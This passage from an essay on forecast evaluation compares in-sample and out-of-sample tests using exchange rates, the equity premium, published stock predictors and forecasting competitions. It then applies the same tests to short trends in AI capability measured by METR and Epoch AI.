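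Low power could still explain this, as Inoue and Kilian suggest for such cases. To check, Clark and McCracken ran the same tests on artificial data simulated from two estimated models, one with constant coefficients and one with the breaks. With constant coefficients, the accuracy test for 1986–2000 favoured the spread in 79.7% of the simulations, and almost none of the results were as poor as the real one. With the breaks, the test favoured the spread in only 1.1% of the simulations, and the real result was near the middle of the simulated range. The full-sample test rejected the null about 99% of the time under both models.

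The model with breaks had an advantage because Clark and McCracken had estimated its breaks from the same data. But low power doesn't easily explain why the constant model failed, and allowing only the noise variance to change gave similar results. At least for this relationship, the evidence contradicts the claim in Inoue and Kilian's November 2002 draft that unstable coefficients don't plausibly explain the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample results.

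Their second application gave a less clear result. The coefficient on stock prices in a model of industrial production fell from 0.149 to 0.039 in 1984. Including stock prices raised the forecast error by 53% over 1986–2000, yet both encompassing tests indicated that they contained useful information. A plausible explanation is that stock prices still had some predictive content, but the model gave them too much weight because of the older data. If so, a forecaster might do better to re-estimate the coefficient using recent data than to drop stock prices.

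### Testing for a forecast breakdown

Sometimes there is no rival model, and the forecaster only wants to know whether the current one has stopped working. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as out-of-sample performance that is significantly worse than the model's in-sample performance. For each forecast, they calculate a "surprise loss", which is the loss from the forecast error minus the model's average loss on the data used to estimate it:

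$$SL_t=L(e_t)-\bar L_{\text{in-sample}}$$

The test divides the average surprise loss by its standard error, and a large positive result indicates a breakdown.

For example, a model estimated once on 100 quarters has an in-sample mean squared error of 1.0, and its next 40 forecasts have a mean squared error of 1.6. The average surprise loss is 0.6. If the errors are independent and normal with a variance of about one, its standard error is

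$$\sqrt2\times\sqrt{\tfrac1{40}+\tfrac1{100}}=0.26$$

The ratio is 2.3, above the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645.

Some of the surprise loss may be ordinary overfitting. With five estimated coefficients, the expected gap between old and new errors is about 0.10 per observation even if nothing has changed, and subtracting it lowers the ratio to 1.9. With twenty coefficients, the gap is about 0.40 and the corrected ratio is 0.8. A large model fitted to a short record can therefore appear to break down when its in-sample fit had overstated its accuracy from the start.

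Comparing a model's errors with its own past errors can also miss a relationship that has ended. The mean squared error of the GDP model with the interest-rate spread fell from 16.1 over 1971–85 to 6.4 over 1986–2000, because GDP growth had become much less volatile. But the model without the spread had an error of only 4.0 over the later period, so adding the spread made the forecasts less accurate. Detecting this requires comparing the model with a rival as well as with its own past.

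Giacomini and Rossi also use the method to predict breakdowns, by checking whether information available when the forecast is made helps explain later surprise losses. This works only for breakdowns that resemble earlier ones in the data.

### Instability in practice

In *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (2021), a survey of the field, Rossi concludes that the forecasting ability of economic predictors changes over time. She finds examples in inflation, output, exchange rates and asset returns. The Federal Reserve and the Survey of Professional Forecasters both predicted too little inflation between 1970 and 1980, then too much for the next two decades. These errors partly cancel in an average over the whole period, much like the opposite effects in Inoue and Kilian's counterexample. The predictors that would have been useful during the 2007–09 recession differed from those that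 worked in normal times.

Rossi argues that researchers should measure changes in forecasting performance directly, because breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause them. For example, the forecasting value of one extra predictor depends on $\beta^2s^2$, where $\beta$ is its coefficient and $s^2$ its variance. If the predictor stops varying, it stops improving the forecasts even though its coefficient hasn't changed. If its coefficient doubles while its standard deviation halves, its value is the same as before once the estimates have adjusted.

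She therefore recommends local measures of performance over averages for the whole evaluation period. A researcher can, for instance, compare two models' accuracy over a moving window of forecasts to see when each did better. As with any search, testing the largest difference among many windows requires a stricter critical value. Each window's average is also noisier because it covers fewer forecasts.

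Rossi also accepts part of Diebold's case for full-sample methods. She writes that if a researcher specifically wants to know whether a model's coefficients changed, there may be better in-sample tests.

### How much old data to use

A forecaster who suspects a change has to decide how far back the estimation data should go. A short window adapts quickly but gives imprecise estimates, while a long one gives precise estimates of what may be an outdated relationship. Suppose a series has a noise variance of one, and its mean shifts by $\delta$ with $m$ observations remaining before the forecast. A window of $w$ observations that reaches back past the break adds this much to the expected squared error:

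$$\left(\delta\,\frac{w-m}{w}\right)^2+\frac1w$$

The first term is the bias from the old data, and the second is estimation error. The table shows the added error for a shift of 0.5 after 100 stable observations.

| Observations since the shift | Expanding window | Rolling window of 60 | Rolling window of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift yet | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.216 | 0.190 | 0.113 |
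| 20 | 0.182 | 0.128 | 0.050 |
| 60 | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| 200 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.050 |

The 20-observation window is best soon after the shift, but in stable periods its added error is five times that of the expanding window. The expanding window recovers slowly because it never drops the old data, though after 200 observations it is again better than the shortest window.

Even a forecaster who knows the date of the shift shouldn't always discard everything before it. Including the last few earlier observations adds very little bias and makes the estimate more precise. The window that minimizes the expected error is

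$$w^*=\frac{m}{1-\dfrac{1}{2m\delta^2}}$$

provided that $2m\delta^2$ is greater than one. Otherwise it is best to use all the data. Ten observations after a shift of 0.5, the best window is about 12 or 13 observations. After a shift of 0.25 it is 50, because a small bias matters less than the noise in a ten-observation average.

In practice, the forecaster must also estimate the date and size of the shift. Pesaran and Timmermann proposed working backward through the data to find the latest break, then estimating the model only on what follows. But a recent break is hard to find. Ten observations after the shift in the table, when choosing the right window matters most, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about a third of the time, even if the researcher already knew its date. Stock and Watson suggested combining forecasts from several models instead, which doesn't require identifying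 the break.

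## How relationships found in past data fared on later data

A predictor that worked in old data but fails in later data may have been spurious from the start, may be real but too weak for the later test to detect, or may have stopped working. Economists have studied such failures in predictors of exchange rates, the stock market as a whole and individual stocks. Forecasting competitions similarly test how well methods forecast later data, using thousands of series instead of one.

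### Exchange rates

By the end of the 1970s, economists had several models that explained exchange rates by money supplies, incomes, interest rates, expected inflation and trade balances. The models fitted the decade's data reasonably well. In *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, Meese and Rogoff (1983) tested three of them against a random walk, which forecasts that the exchange rate will not change.

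Their monthly data ran from March 1973, the start of floating rates, to June 1981. They made the first forecasts with 45 months of data and re-estimated every model each month. They also gave the models the actual later values of money supplies, incomes and the other explanatory variables, which no real forecaster has. A model therefore couldn't fail just because those variables were hard to predict.

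In their main versions, none of the three models beat the random walk at any horizon from one month to a year. The table shows root mean squared errors, roughly in percent, for one-year forecasts from a variant that uses price levels instead of the monetary variables. The models are named after the economists who developed them.

| Dollar exchange rate | Random walk | Frenkel-Bilson | Dornbusch-Frankel | Hooper-Morton |
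|---|---|---|---|---|
| German mark | 12.98 | 15.25 | 16.89 | 17.52 |
| Japanese yen | 18.31 | 21.80 | 20.55 | 20.65 |
| British pound | 9.96 | 12.51 | 12.28 | 14.77 |
| Trade-weighted average | 8.65 | 10.48 | 9.52 | 9.45 |

Meese and Rogoff tried many other variants, and a few did slightly better than the random walk for one exchange rate at one horizon. Some averages of two forecasts also beat it, but none did so for more than one exchange rate.

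Estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason the models failed at short horizons, even though the first forecasts came from models with several coefficients and fewer than four years of data. In a companion chapter, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983), Meese and Rogoff reduced this error by taking the coefficients from economic theory and earlier studies of money demand. They tried a grid of plausible values and estimated only the intercept. No combination of values on the grid beat the random walk at horizons under a year, though some did at longer horizons. These results don't show whether the models were wrong all along or had stopped working, perhaps because of the oil shocks or the breakdown of the usual money-demand equations.

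Mark (1995), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, regressed multi-period changes in the exchange rate on the gap between the rate and a "fundamental value". The fit improved as the horizon lengthened, and the pseudo-out-of-sample forecasts generally beat the random walk at the longer horizons. But agencies revise economic data, and Faust, Rogers and Wright (2001), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting*, repeated the exercise with dozens of successive editions of the OECD's database. Mark's favourable results for the German mark and the yen appeared only with editions from a two-year window.

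### The low-power explanation

Kilian and Taylor (2001), in *Why is it so Difficult to Beat the Random Walk Forecast* (published as an article in 2003), make the most developed case that the relationship is real and the forecasting tests fail to detect it. In their model, an exchange rate near its equilibrium behaves like a random walk because traders disagree about whether it is too high or too low. When it moves far enough away, more traders agree that it is mispriced, and their trades push it back. Kilian and Taylor define equilibrium by relative consumer prices and estimate the model for seven dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 2000. A 20% deviation shrinks by half in four or five quarters, while a 1% deviation takes three to four years to do so.

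If this is right, a short record may contain few of the large deviations that make exchange rates predictable. Kilian and Taylor simulated data from their estimated model for Germany and tested whether the current deviation predicts later changes in the exchange rate. All the tests used a 10% significance level and had about the correct size.

| Length of record | Power of in-sample tests | Power of pseudo-out-of-sample tests |
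|---|---|---|
| 104 quarters | about 90% | about 50–60% |
| 208 quarters | virtually 100% | 96–99% |

The actual data covered 104 quarters. At a three-year horizon, one version of the in-sample test rejected the random walk for six of the seven currencies, and another version rejected it for five. The pseudo-out-of-sample tests found significant evidence against it only for Britain and, at three years, for Switzerland. Kilian and Taylor argue that this gap is to be expected because the out-of-sample tests have low power. They add that both kinds of test find the strongest evidence at intermediate horizons.

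The forecasting tests provide little evidence here, and two rejections in seven hardly count against the model. If the tests were independent, the chance of exactly two rejections would be about 12% whether no currency were predictable or all seven were and each test had 55% power. Exchange rates against the dollar aren't independent, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The out-of-sample results don't count in the model's favour either, so the case for it depends on the in-sample results. Those are weaker because Kilian and Taylor chose the form of the model partly by what worked best on the data they then tested. The power estimates also assume that the fitted model is true. If exchange rates return to equilibrium more weakly than the model implies, the in-sample test has less power as well.

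In *Exchange Rate Models Are Not As Bad As You Think*, Engel, Mark and West make a different objection, that beating a random walk is too demanding a test because standard models themselves typically imply little ability to do so. If today's exchange rate already reflects what traders expect about future policy and growth, most of its later movement comes from news. A model can then explain exchange rates correctly and still be of little use for forecasting them. This answers only part of Meese and Rogoff's challenge, because they gave their models the later values of the explanatory variables, which included the news.

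Later data suggest that part of the early failure was specific to its time. Engel and Wu (2024), in *Exchange Rate Models are Better than You Think*, estimate a model that includes monetary variables, the US trade balance and measures of global risk and demand for liquid assets. It fits poorly from the 1970s through the early 1990s, and its fit improves almost continuously from then to the present. They attribute the improvement to inflation targeting, which they think removed the scope for self-fulfilling expectations. The model explains exchange rates in-sample, which doesn't establish that anyone could have forecast them. But the improvement suggests that a relationship can strengthen over time, so a model that failed in 1981 may be worth testing again.

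The record of exchange rate forecasting is still mixed. Ince, Molodtsova and Papell studied eight dollar exchange rates from 1973 to 2014 using the variables in the Taylor rule, a formula that relates a central bank's interest rate to inflation and economic activity. They report strong evidence of short-run out-of-sample predictability, and much weaker evidence for the traditional models. Darvas (2020), in *Forecasting Exchange Rates of Major Currencies with Long Maturity Rates*, lists other positive results but also quotes a 2013 survey by Rossi. She found the evidence mostly unfavourable to traditional predictors, except possibly the monetary model at very long horizons. Researchers have tried models on the same few exchange rates for four decades, so some successes would turn up by chance.

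### The equity premium

The equity premium is the return on the stock market minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. Many papers report that dividend yields, interest rates, company share issues and similar variables can predict it, usually based on an in-sample regression. In *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal and Welch tested whether these variables would have helped an investor who knew only the data available at the time to predict the premium better than the average of all past premiums did. In their working paper, they found that none of the variables would have helped.

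The version published in 2008 adds that the models had predicted poorly for about thirty years, both in-sample and out-of-sample. Out-of-sample tests lose statistical power by splitting the data, but that loss can't explain the in-sample failure.

John Cochrane replied, also in 2008, with a simulation that assumes the premium is predictable. In his artificial data, all variation in the dividend yield comes from changes in expected returns. Forecasts at least as poor as those Goyal and Welch reported still appeared in roughly 30% to 40% of the samples. He concluded that such failures don't refute predictability, though they suggest investors will struggle to profit from it.

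Hansen and Timmermann's large-sample formula gives a similar answer and also shows how much weight to give a failure. The table gives the chance that using a predictor that truly explains 0.5% of the variance of monthly returns raises the forecast error, assuming 85 years of data and a constant coefficient.

| Forecasts start | Real predictor fails | Worthless predictor fails |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way through the record | 31% | 86% |
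| Three quarters of the way through | 35% | 72% |

A worthless predictor is 2.8 times as likely as this real one to fail the out-of-sample test when the test starts early, and about twice as likely when it starts late. Failure is therefore evidence against a predictor, but not strong evidence. The full-sample t-test isn't decisive either, because it would detect the real predictor only about 62% of the time.

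Low power is a less convincing explanation for the results of the whole list. If every predictor were as good as the one in the table, about two thirds should have beaten the average. Several are different ratios that use the same stock prices, so they tend to fail together, but a result in which none succeeds is still hard to attribute to bad luck alone.

John Campbell and Samuel Thompson (2008) tried to reduce the estimation error. They set a coefficient to zero whenever its estimated sign contradicted theory, and the forecast to zero whenever it implied a negative premium. With these restrictions, most of the predictors they studied beat the historical average. The first restriction matters most early in the record. If the true coefficient is as large as its standard error, the estimate has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and using it then makes the forecast worse than ignoring the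 predictor. The restrictions come from economic theory, which leaves less room to search for ones that happen to work. But Campbell and Thompson proposed them after the unrestricted forecasts were known to have failed, so their result is a less independent test than if the restrictions had been specified beforehand.

They also showed that a tiny improvement can be valuable. Consider an investor who weighs expected return against variance. Let $S$ be the market's average monthly premium divided by its standard deviation, and $R^2$ the share of variance that the predictor explains. Using the predictor multiplies the investor's average return above the safe rate by

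$$\frac{S^2+R^2}{S^2(1-R^2)}$$

Kolev and Karapandza (2017), in *Out-of-sample equity premium predictability and sample split–invariant inference*, report an average premium of 0.62% a month and a standard deviation of 5.59%, so the squared Sharpe ratio, $S^2$, is 0.0123. A forecast with an $R^2$ of only 0.5% then raises the average return by about 41%, assuming the investor knows the true coefficient and makes large bets when the forecast is favourable.

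Kolev and Karapandza mainly studied how the starting date of the evaluation affects the results. They tested 21 predictors, 15 of them from Goyal and Welch's study, with every split from 5% to 95% of the way through the data. Whether a predictor passed often depended on the split. They then combined the evidence from all the splits and used a bootstrap to account for the search over dates. The results broadly agreed with ordinary in-sample tests, and a joint test of all 21 predictors rejected the hypothesis that none had any value.

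Kolev and Karapandza present their result as contrary to Goyal and Welch's, but the two studies measure different things. Kolev and Karapandza use Clark and West's adjusted statistic, which can count in favour of a predictor that made the actual forecasts worse. Both studies can therefore be right if the premium is predictable in the population but the historical average is still the better forecast for an investor.

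### Papers written after the warning

Goyal and Welch's critique became well known, so later authors had good reason to test their predictors out of sample. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) examined 29 variables from 26 papers published after 2008. They kept the original sample periods and extended the data to the end of 2021.

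More than a third of the new variables were no longer significant even in sample. Of those that were still significant, half performed poorly out of sample. A small number still performed reasonably well both in sample and out of sample.

The in-sample failures are surprising because most of the data were not new. If a predictor has a t-statistic of 2.5 on 50 years of data and is useless in the next ten, its t-statistic for all 60 years will average about 2.3, with only about a 22% chance of falling below 1.96. A failure rate above one third suggests that many of the original t-statistics were below 2.5, that many results depended on details of the original regression, or that some relationships reversed. We can't tell which from Goyal and colleagues' headline numbers.

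Their evidence also shows that a full-sample test can expose a bad predictor once there are enough new data. In an earlier version of the study, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, Welch, Goyal and Zafirov recommended using both kinds of test. They wanted a good predictor to have a significant in-sample statistic, similar coefficients in both halves of the record, and good out-of-sample results.

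### Published predictors of individual stock returns

Separately, researchers have tried to predict which stocks will do better than others. A typical study sorts stocks by some characteristic, such as recent returns or the ratio of book value to price, then measures the return from buying the stocks at one end of the ranking and selling short those at the other. There are many such studies, each with a known sample period and publication date.

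David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff (2016) used those dates to separate two causes of failure. They rebuilt 97 published predictors and measured each one's returns in three periods: the original sample, the few years between the end of that sample and publication, and the years after publication. The researchers who found a predictor couldn't have used data from the middle period, and few investors knew about the predictor then, so any decline in that period should come mainly from statistical bias. After publication, investors can also trade on the finding, which moves prices and reduces the predictor's returns.

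Average returns were 26% lower between the end of the original sample and publication than in the original sample, and 58% lower after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper limit on the statistical bias, because some investors may have learned of a result from a working paper. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to publication. As support, they found that returns fell less among stocks that are costly or risky to trade, where known patterns are harder to exploit.

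Selecting predictors for statistical significance can produce the 26% decline even if every predictor is real, so the figure doesn't measure the share of findings that were false. If journals publish only t-statistics above 1.96 and a predictor's true t-value is 2, the published t-statistics average 2.77. The return will then be 28% lower on new data, on average, although nothing about the stock market has changed. With a true value of 3, the decline is only 8%, and with a true value of 1 it is 60%. The same average decline could also come from a few worthless predictors among many strong ones.

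Plain overfitting can add to the decline when a trading strategy has many coefficients. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, study this without any search or structural change. In the simplest version of their set-up, a trader regresses one asset's returns on $p$ signals over $T$ periods and takes positions in proportion to the forecasts. If the signals' true explained variance is $\theta$ times the noise variance, the share of the average in-sample profit that survives on new data is about

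$$\frac{\theta}{\theta+p/T}$$

With $\theta=0.005$ and 120 months of data, one signal keeps about 38% of its apparent profit and five signals keep 11%. With 600 months, one signal keeps 75%. In a more realistic simulation of commodity futures with a ten-year test period, only 30% of the in-sample Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by its standard deviation) remains. Complexity and record length have the same effects in Goyal and colleagues' data. McLean and Pontiff's portfolios have almost no estimated coefficients, so selection for publication is a more likely source of their 26% drop in returns.

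Andrew Chen and Tom Zimmermann (2020) estimated the bias from publication directly, using the spread of returns across 156 published predictors. If most predictors were noise that had passed a publication threshold, their returns would be bunched just above it. The actual returns vary far more, and Chen and Zimmermann put the bias at only about 12%.

Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts (2018) collected accounting data from before 1963, the year when the data in such studies usually begin, and tested 36 predictors on returns that the original studies had not used. Publication decades later can't have affected those returns. Most of the predictors did much worse than in their original samples, and Linnainmaa and Roberts concluded that the majority were probably products of data snooping. However, accounting practices and markets were different in the 1930s and 1940s, so some relationships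 may not have existed yet.

Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller (2020) studied 39 stock markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. If the decline came mainly from statistical bias, it would be unclear why other countries didn't show it too. Trading by US investors is one explanation, but only if barriers to trading abroad are large.

Chen, Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann mechanically generated about 29,000 accounting ratios and kept those with t-statistics above 2. These predictors retained about half their returns after the original sample periods, roughly the same as predictors from peer-reviewed papers. Economic reasoning and peer review thus seem to have added little protection against false findings beyond the significance threshold. But because about half the return persisted even for mechanically generated ratios, in-sample significance did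 provide a good deal of information about later returns.

### Forecasting competitions

A single long series gives only one history on which to judge a method. The M-competitions, begun by the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis, test many methods on many series. The organizers hold back the last observations of each series and score participants' forecasts against them. The 1982 competition had 1,001 series, the third (M3, published in 2000) had 3,003 and the fourth (M4, held in 2018) had 100,000.

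Testing on thousands of series solves much of the problem of statistical power. If a method beats its rival on 52% of series, the advantage is too small to notice in any one of them, but over 3,003 independent series that rate is more than two standard errors above 50%.

Elaborate methods can usually fit past data more closely than simple ones. But Makridakis and his colleagues concluded from the first competition that statistically sophisticated methods do not necessarily forecast better, and he and Michèle Hibon reached the same conclusion from M3. Averages of several methods tended to beat the individual methods. In M4, all six entries based purely on machine learning did worse than a simple average of three exponential-smoothing methods, which give recent observations more weight than older ones. The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network trained across many series.

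The competitions give good reason not to choose a method by raw fit, but no side in the econometric dispute recommends that. Baki Billah, Maxwell King, Ralph Snyder and Anne Koehler (2006) made a more relevant comparison, using exponential-smoothing models in simulations and on the M3 series. One approach chose the model by its accuracy on withheld data. The other used all the data and an information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. Both were scored on observations that neither had used. The information criteria did better, with a slight advantage for Akaike's, which is close to what Diebold would predict.

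The result applies to a small family of simple models with short individual records. The fifth competition (M5, held in 2020) asked for sales forecasts for thousands of related products at Walmart, and machine-learning methods took the top places. Successful teams relied heavily on repeated holdouts from the last weeks of the data to tune their models. Such flexible methods often have no convenient count of coefficients to penalize, and there were enough related series that teams could hold some data back with little loss.

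The competition results are averages over many series, mostly from business and economics. A method that is the most accurate on average can be a poor choice for a particular series that has just had a structural break.

### New data compared with simulated forecasts

Inoue and Kilian's argument against splitting the sample doesn't apply to new data, because a researcher can fit a model to the whole record and then wait for later data to test it, without holding any back. Their argument is about how to use the data available now, so one can accept it and still value later evidence highly.

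New observations also could not have influenced the search that produced the model, including searches by other people. A predictor of the equity premium that failed badly in the crash of 2008 is less likely to be published, so published simulated forecasts through that year will tend to look better than they should. Only data that arrive after publication can show how people respond to the finding. That response seems to account for more than half of the decline that McLean and Pontiff measured.

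A failure on new data doesn't by itself show what caused it. Meese and Rogoff had to fix the coefficients in advance to rule out estimation error, and McLean and Pontiff needed the period between the end of a study's sample and its publication to isolate statistical bias. With only a single comparison of before and after, they would have found the same declines but couldn't have explained them.

On the whole, in-sample results for individual stocks overstated later returns, often substantially, but they were still useful. The M3 comparison favours full-sample criteria for choosing among a few simple models. The evidence on exchange rates and the equity premium is less conclusive than the amount of research suggests, because each has only one history and the effects are small.

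Waiting for new data is also a slow way to settle such cases. If a real predictor has a noncentral t-value of 2.5 over 50 years, a one-sided 5% test that uses only new data needs about 49 more years to reach 80% power. Studies of individual stocks and forecasting competitions avoid this delay by pooling many short records.

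## What each test can show about short series of AI progress

AI progress, like an exchange rate, has only one history, and only a few years of it are usable. But AI capability changes much faster than exchange rates or stock returns. Two growth rates that fit the past about equally well can give very different predictions for a year ahead, so forecasters may not have to wait decades for new data to show which is more accurate.

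### The two main series

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the better-known series. It starts from a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each one, usually by timing people who try it. An AI system then attempts every task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as the human time $t$ rises:

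$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system can work on its own.

Evaluating one system takes about a thousand attempts but adds only one point to the trend. When METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 systems, 11 of which had been state of the art at release. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. The table shows doubling times in days, with METR's intervals where it gives them.

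| Period | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The long-run figure hardly moved, partly because METR kept the old estimates for systems from before 2023. The other two fell mainly because METR remeasured many of the same systems. The original GPT-4's estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones.

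Individual horizons are also very uncertain. METR put Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake that had made its fitted curves too shallow, and the correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. The task set was also running out of difficult tasks. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR (2026) called the expanded set "nearly saturated" in a progress report. Since May, METR has also warned on the page that tracks the series, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

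The research organization Epoch AI avoids depending on a single set of tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind its Capabilities Index. They give each AI system a capability $C$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and assume that the system's score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

All these numbers are estimated together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, so a new benchmark can change the estimated capability of an old system. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, with an interval of 0.45 to 0.67. This trend is still short despite the large number of scores, because only the few systems that advanced the frontier determine its slope.

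### A line and a curve with twelve points

Suppose someone measures a capability at 12 equally spaced dates and takes logarithms. If the doubling time is constant, the points scatter around a straight line. If growth is speeding up, they scatter around a curve that bends upwards:

$$y_t=a+bt+ct^2+u_t$$

The noise $u_t$ is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. A line can imitate part of the $t^2$ term, so only the remainder tells us anything about the bend. With a line fitted to the first $n$ points, the remainder at date $t$ is

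$$r_n(t)=\left(t-\frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2-\frac{n^2-1}{12}$$

The information about the bend is the sum of its squares over the sample, which determines the standard error:

$$S_n=\frac{n(n^2-1)(n^2-4)}{180},\qquad se(\hat c)=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{S_n}}$$

| Points used | $S_n$ | Standard error of the bend | Share of the 12-point information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 0.267σ | 1% |
| 8 | 168 | 0.077σ | 13% |
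| 10 | 528 | 0.044σ | 40% |
| 12 | 1,335 | 0.027σ | 100% |

The standard error from the first eight points is 2.8 times the one from all twelve. Now use those eight points to forecast point 12, where the remainder is $7.5^2-5.25=51$. The added expected squared errors are

$$\text{without the bend: } 51^2c^2\qquad\qquad\text{with the bend: } \frac{51^2\sigma^2}{168}$$

The two forecasts tie when $c=\sigma/\sqrt{168}$, because an extra term improves the forecast only if its coefficient is larger than its standard error. With all twelve points, a bend of this size is 2.8 standard errors from zero, and a 5% t-test detects it 71% of the time. So a bend that the full-sample test would usually detect gives the forecast with the extra term no advantage in the pseudo-out-of-sample comparison. Scoring point 9, 10 or 11 instead leaves the tie at the same value of $c$, because the remainder appears on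 both sides and cancels.

The errors at this tie are large. If $\sigma$ is 0.3, so that measurements typically miss the trend by about a third, leaving out the bend makes the forecast of point 12 too low by a factor of about 3.3. Estimating the bend instead adds an error that is typically as large but can go in either direction. The curve comes closer to the actual value than the straight line does about 62% of the time, but when it is further off, the gap tends to be larger, so the mean squared errors are equal.

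A researcher can learn more from the forecast by testing the size of the line's error than by just seeing which forecast was closer. If $\sigma$ is known and there is no bend, the line's forecast error at point 12 has a standard deviation of $1.57\sigma$, including estimation error. The bend at the tie shifts that error by $3.94\sigma$, so a 5% test of the error detects the bend about 71% of the time, modestly less than the 80% for the full-sample test with $\sigma$ known.

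Hansen and Timmermann's 42% figure for the loss from a late split doesn't apply to a time trend, because splitting a trend leaves far less information for the first estimation. With a stationary predictor, the first eight of twelve observations would contain two thirds of the information, and an effect at the break-even point would be detectable in the full sample only about 19% of the time. With a time trend, information about a bend grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of observations, so the first eight contain only about an eighth of it.

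Re-estimating both models after each new point recovers some of the loss. When the models forecast each of points 9 to 12 from all the points before it, the line and the curve do equally well at a smaller bend, which the full-sample test would detect 36% of the time. Fitting both models only once puts the curve at a particular disadvantage.

Full-sample estimates of a bend have their own weakness, because half of their information comes from the first and last points, a quarter from each. In METR's series, the first points are for systems that METR hasn't run on the new tasks, and the last are closest to the limit of what the tasks can measure. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, lowering the last of twelve points by 40%, which is within the range of actual revisions, shifts the bend's t-statistic by about 0.9.

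### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6

METR published its three doubling times on 29 January 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week later, on 5 February. The trends couldn't have been fitted to its result. Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November, 73 days before, so a doubling time of $D$ days gives a forecast of

$$320\times2^{73/D}\ \text{minutes}$$

The trend since 2019 gives a forecast of 414 minutes, the trend since 2023 gives 471 and the trend since 2024 gives 566. METR's corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 was 719 minutes. All three forecasts were too low, and the one based on the shortest period was the closest.

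This is weak evidence for the fastest trend. The highest forecast is only 1.4 times the lowest, while the top of Opus 4.5's interval is 4.3 times the bottom. Starting from 729 minutes instead of 320, even the slowest trend would have predicted 943. The interval somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it allows for an entirely new draw of tasks and both systems attempted largely the same ones. But the result also depends on which tasks METR counts and how it handles errors in the human times:

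| Measurement of Opus 4.6 | Minutes | Closest forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 719 | 566 (trend since 2024) |
| All tasks, adjusted for errors in human times | 458 | 471 (trend since 2023) |
| Private tasks only | 431 | 414 (trend since 2019) |

The last two rows are only indicative, because similar changes could also affect the starting value for Opus 4.5. METR doesn't regard the private-task figure as a correction. The drop came almost entirely from a few public optimization tasks, and METR thinks Opus 4.6's high scores on them were legitimate. METR is also very unsure of the adjustment for human times. Still, any of the three trends can perform best in this comparison, depending on a choice on which reasonable analysts could differ.

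The measurement also changed between the forecast and the outcome. The 320-minute figure came from before the March correction and the 719-minute figure from after it. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by 10%, for instance, the forecasts would fall to 373, 424 and 510 minutes, and all of them would miss by more. Starting from Opus 4.5 is also a simplification, since a fitted trend line doesn't usually pass through the last point. If the starting system is unusually strong or weak, every forecast shifts by the same percentage.

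No one recorded these three forecasts in January, either. The doubling times were public, but the decision to start from Opus 4.5 and score Opus 4.6 came later. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex in February, and its horizon was shorter than Opus 4.6's. Opus 4.6 is the natural choice for a trend in the best available systems, but a genuine forecast would have required stating that rule in advance.

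### The data a forecaster had at the time

Diebold warns that a realistic comparison needs data as first published, and that warning applies strongly to this series. Someone forecasting in December 2025 would have had estimates from the old tasks, which put Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes and gave longer doubling times for the recent periods.

| Period used for the trend | Forecast from the old data | Forecast from the January 2026 data |
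|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 374 | 414 |
| Since 2023 | 392 | 471 |
| Since 2024 | 460 | 566 |

An analyst who now simulates the December forecast with the revised data would therefore get 566 minutes from the fastest trend, while a forecaster at the time would have gotten 460. That difference is larger than the one between the 2019 and 2023 trends in either column. It arises even though the estimate includes no later AI systems, because the revision reflects what was later learned about which tasks were confusing, badly scored or missing.

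Using the old data throughout would not completely solve this. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the new tasks, so a forecast in the old units has no exactly matching outcome. With economic data, the forecaster can at least choose between the first published figure and a later revision, but here someone would need to run Opus 4.6 on the old tasks as well.

Epoch's capability scores raise the same issue in a less obvious way. A researcher can end the trend line at a past date but still use scores estimated jointly from all the benchmark results, including later ones. To reproduce the original forecast, the researcher has to re-estimate the scores using only the results available at that date, then fit the trend.

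### Forecasts over nine months

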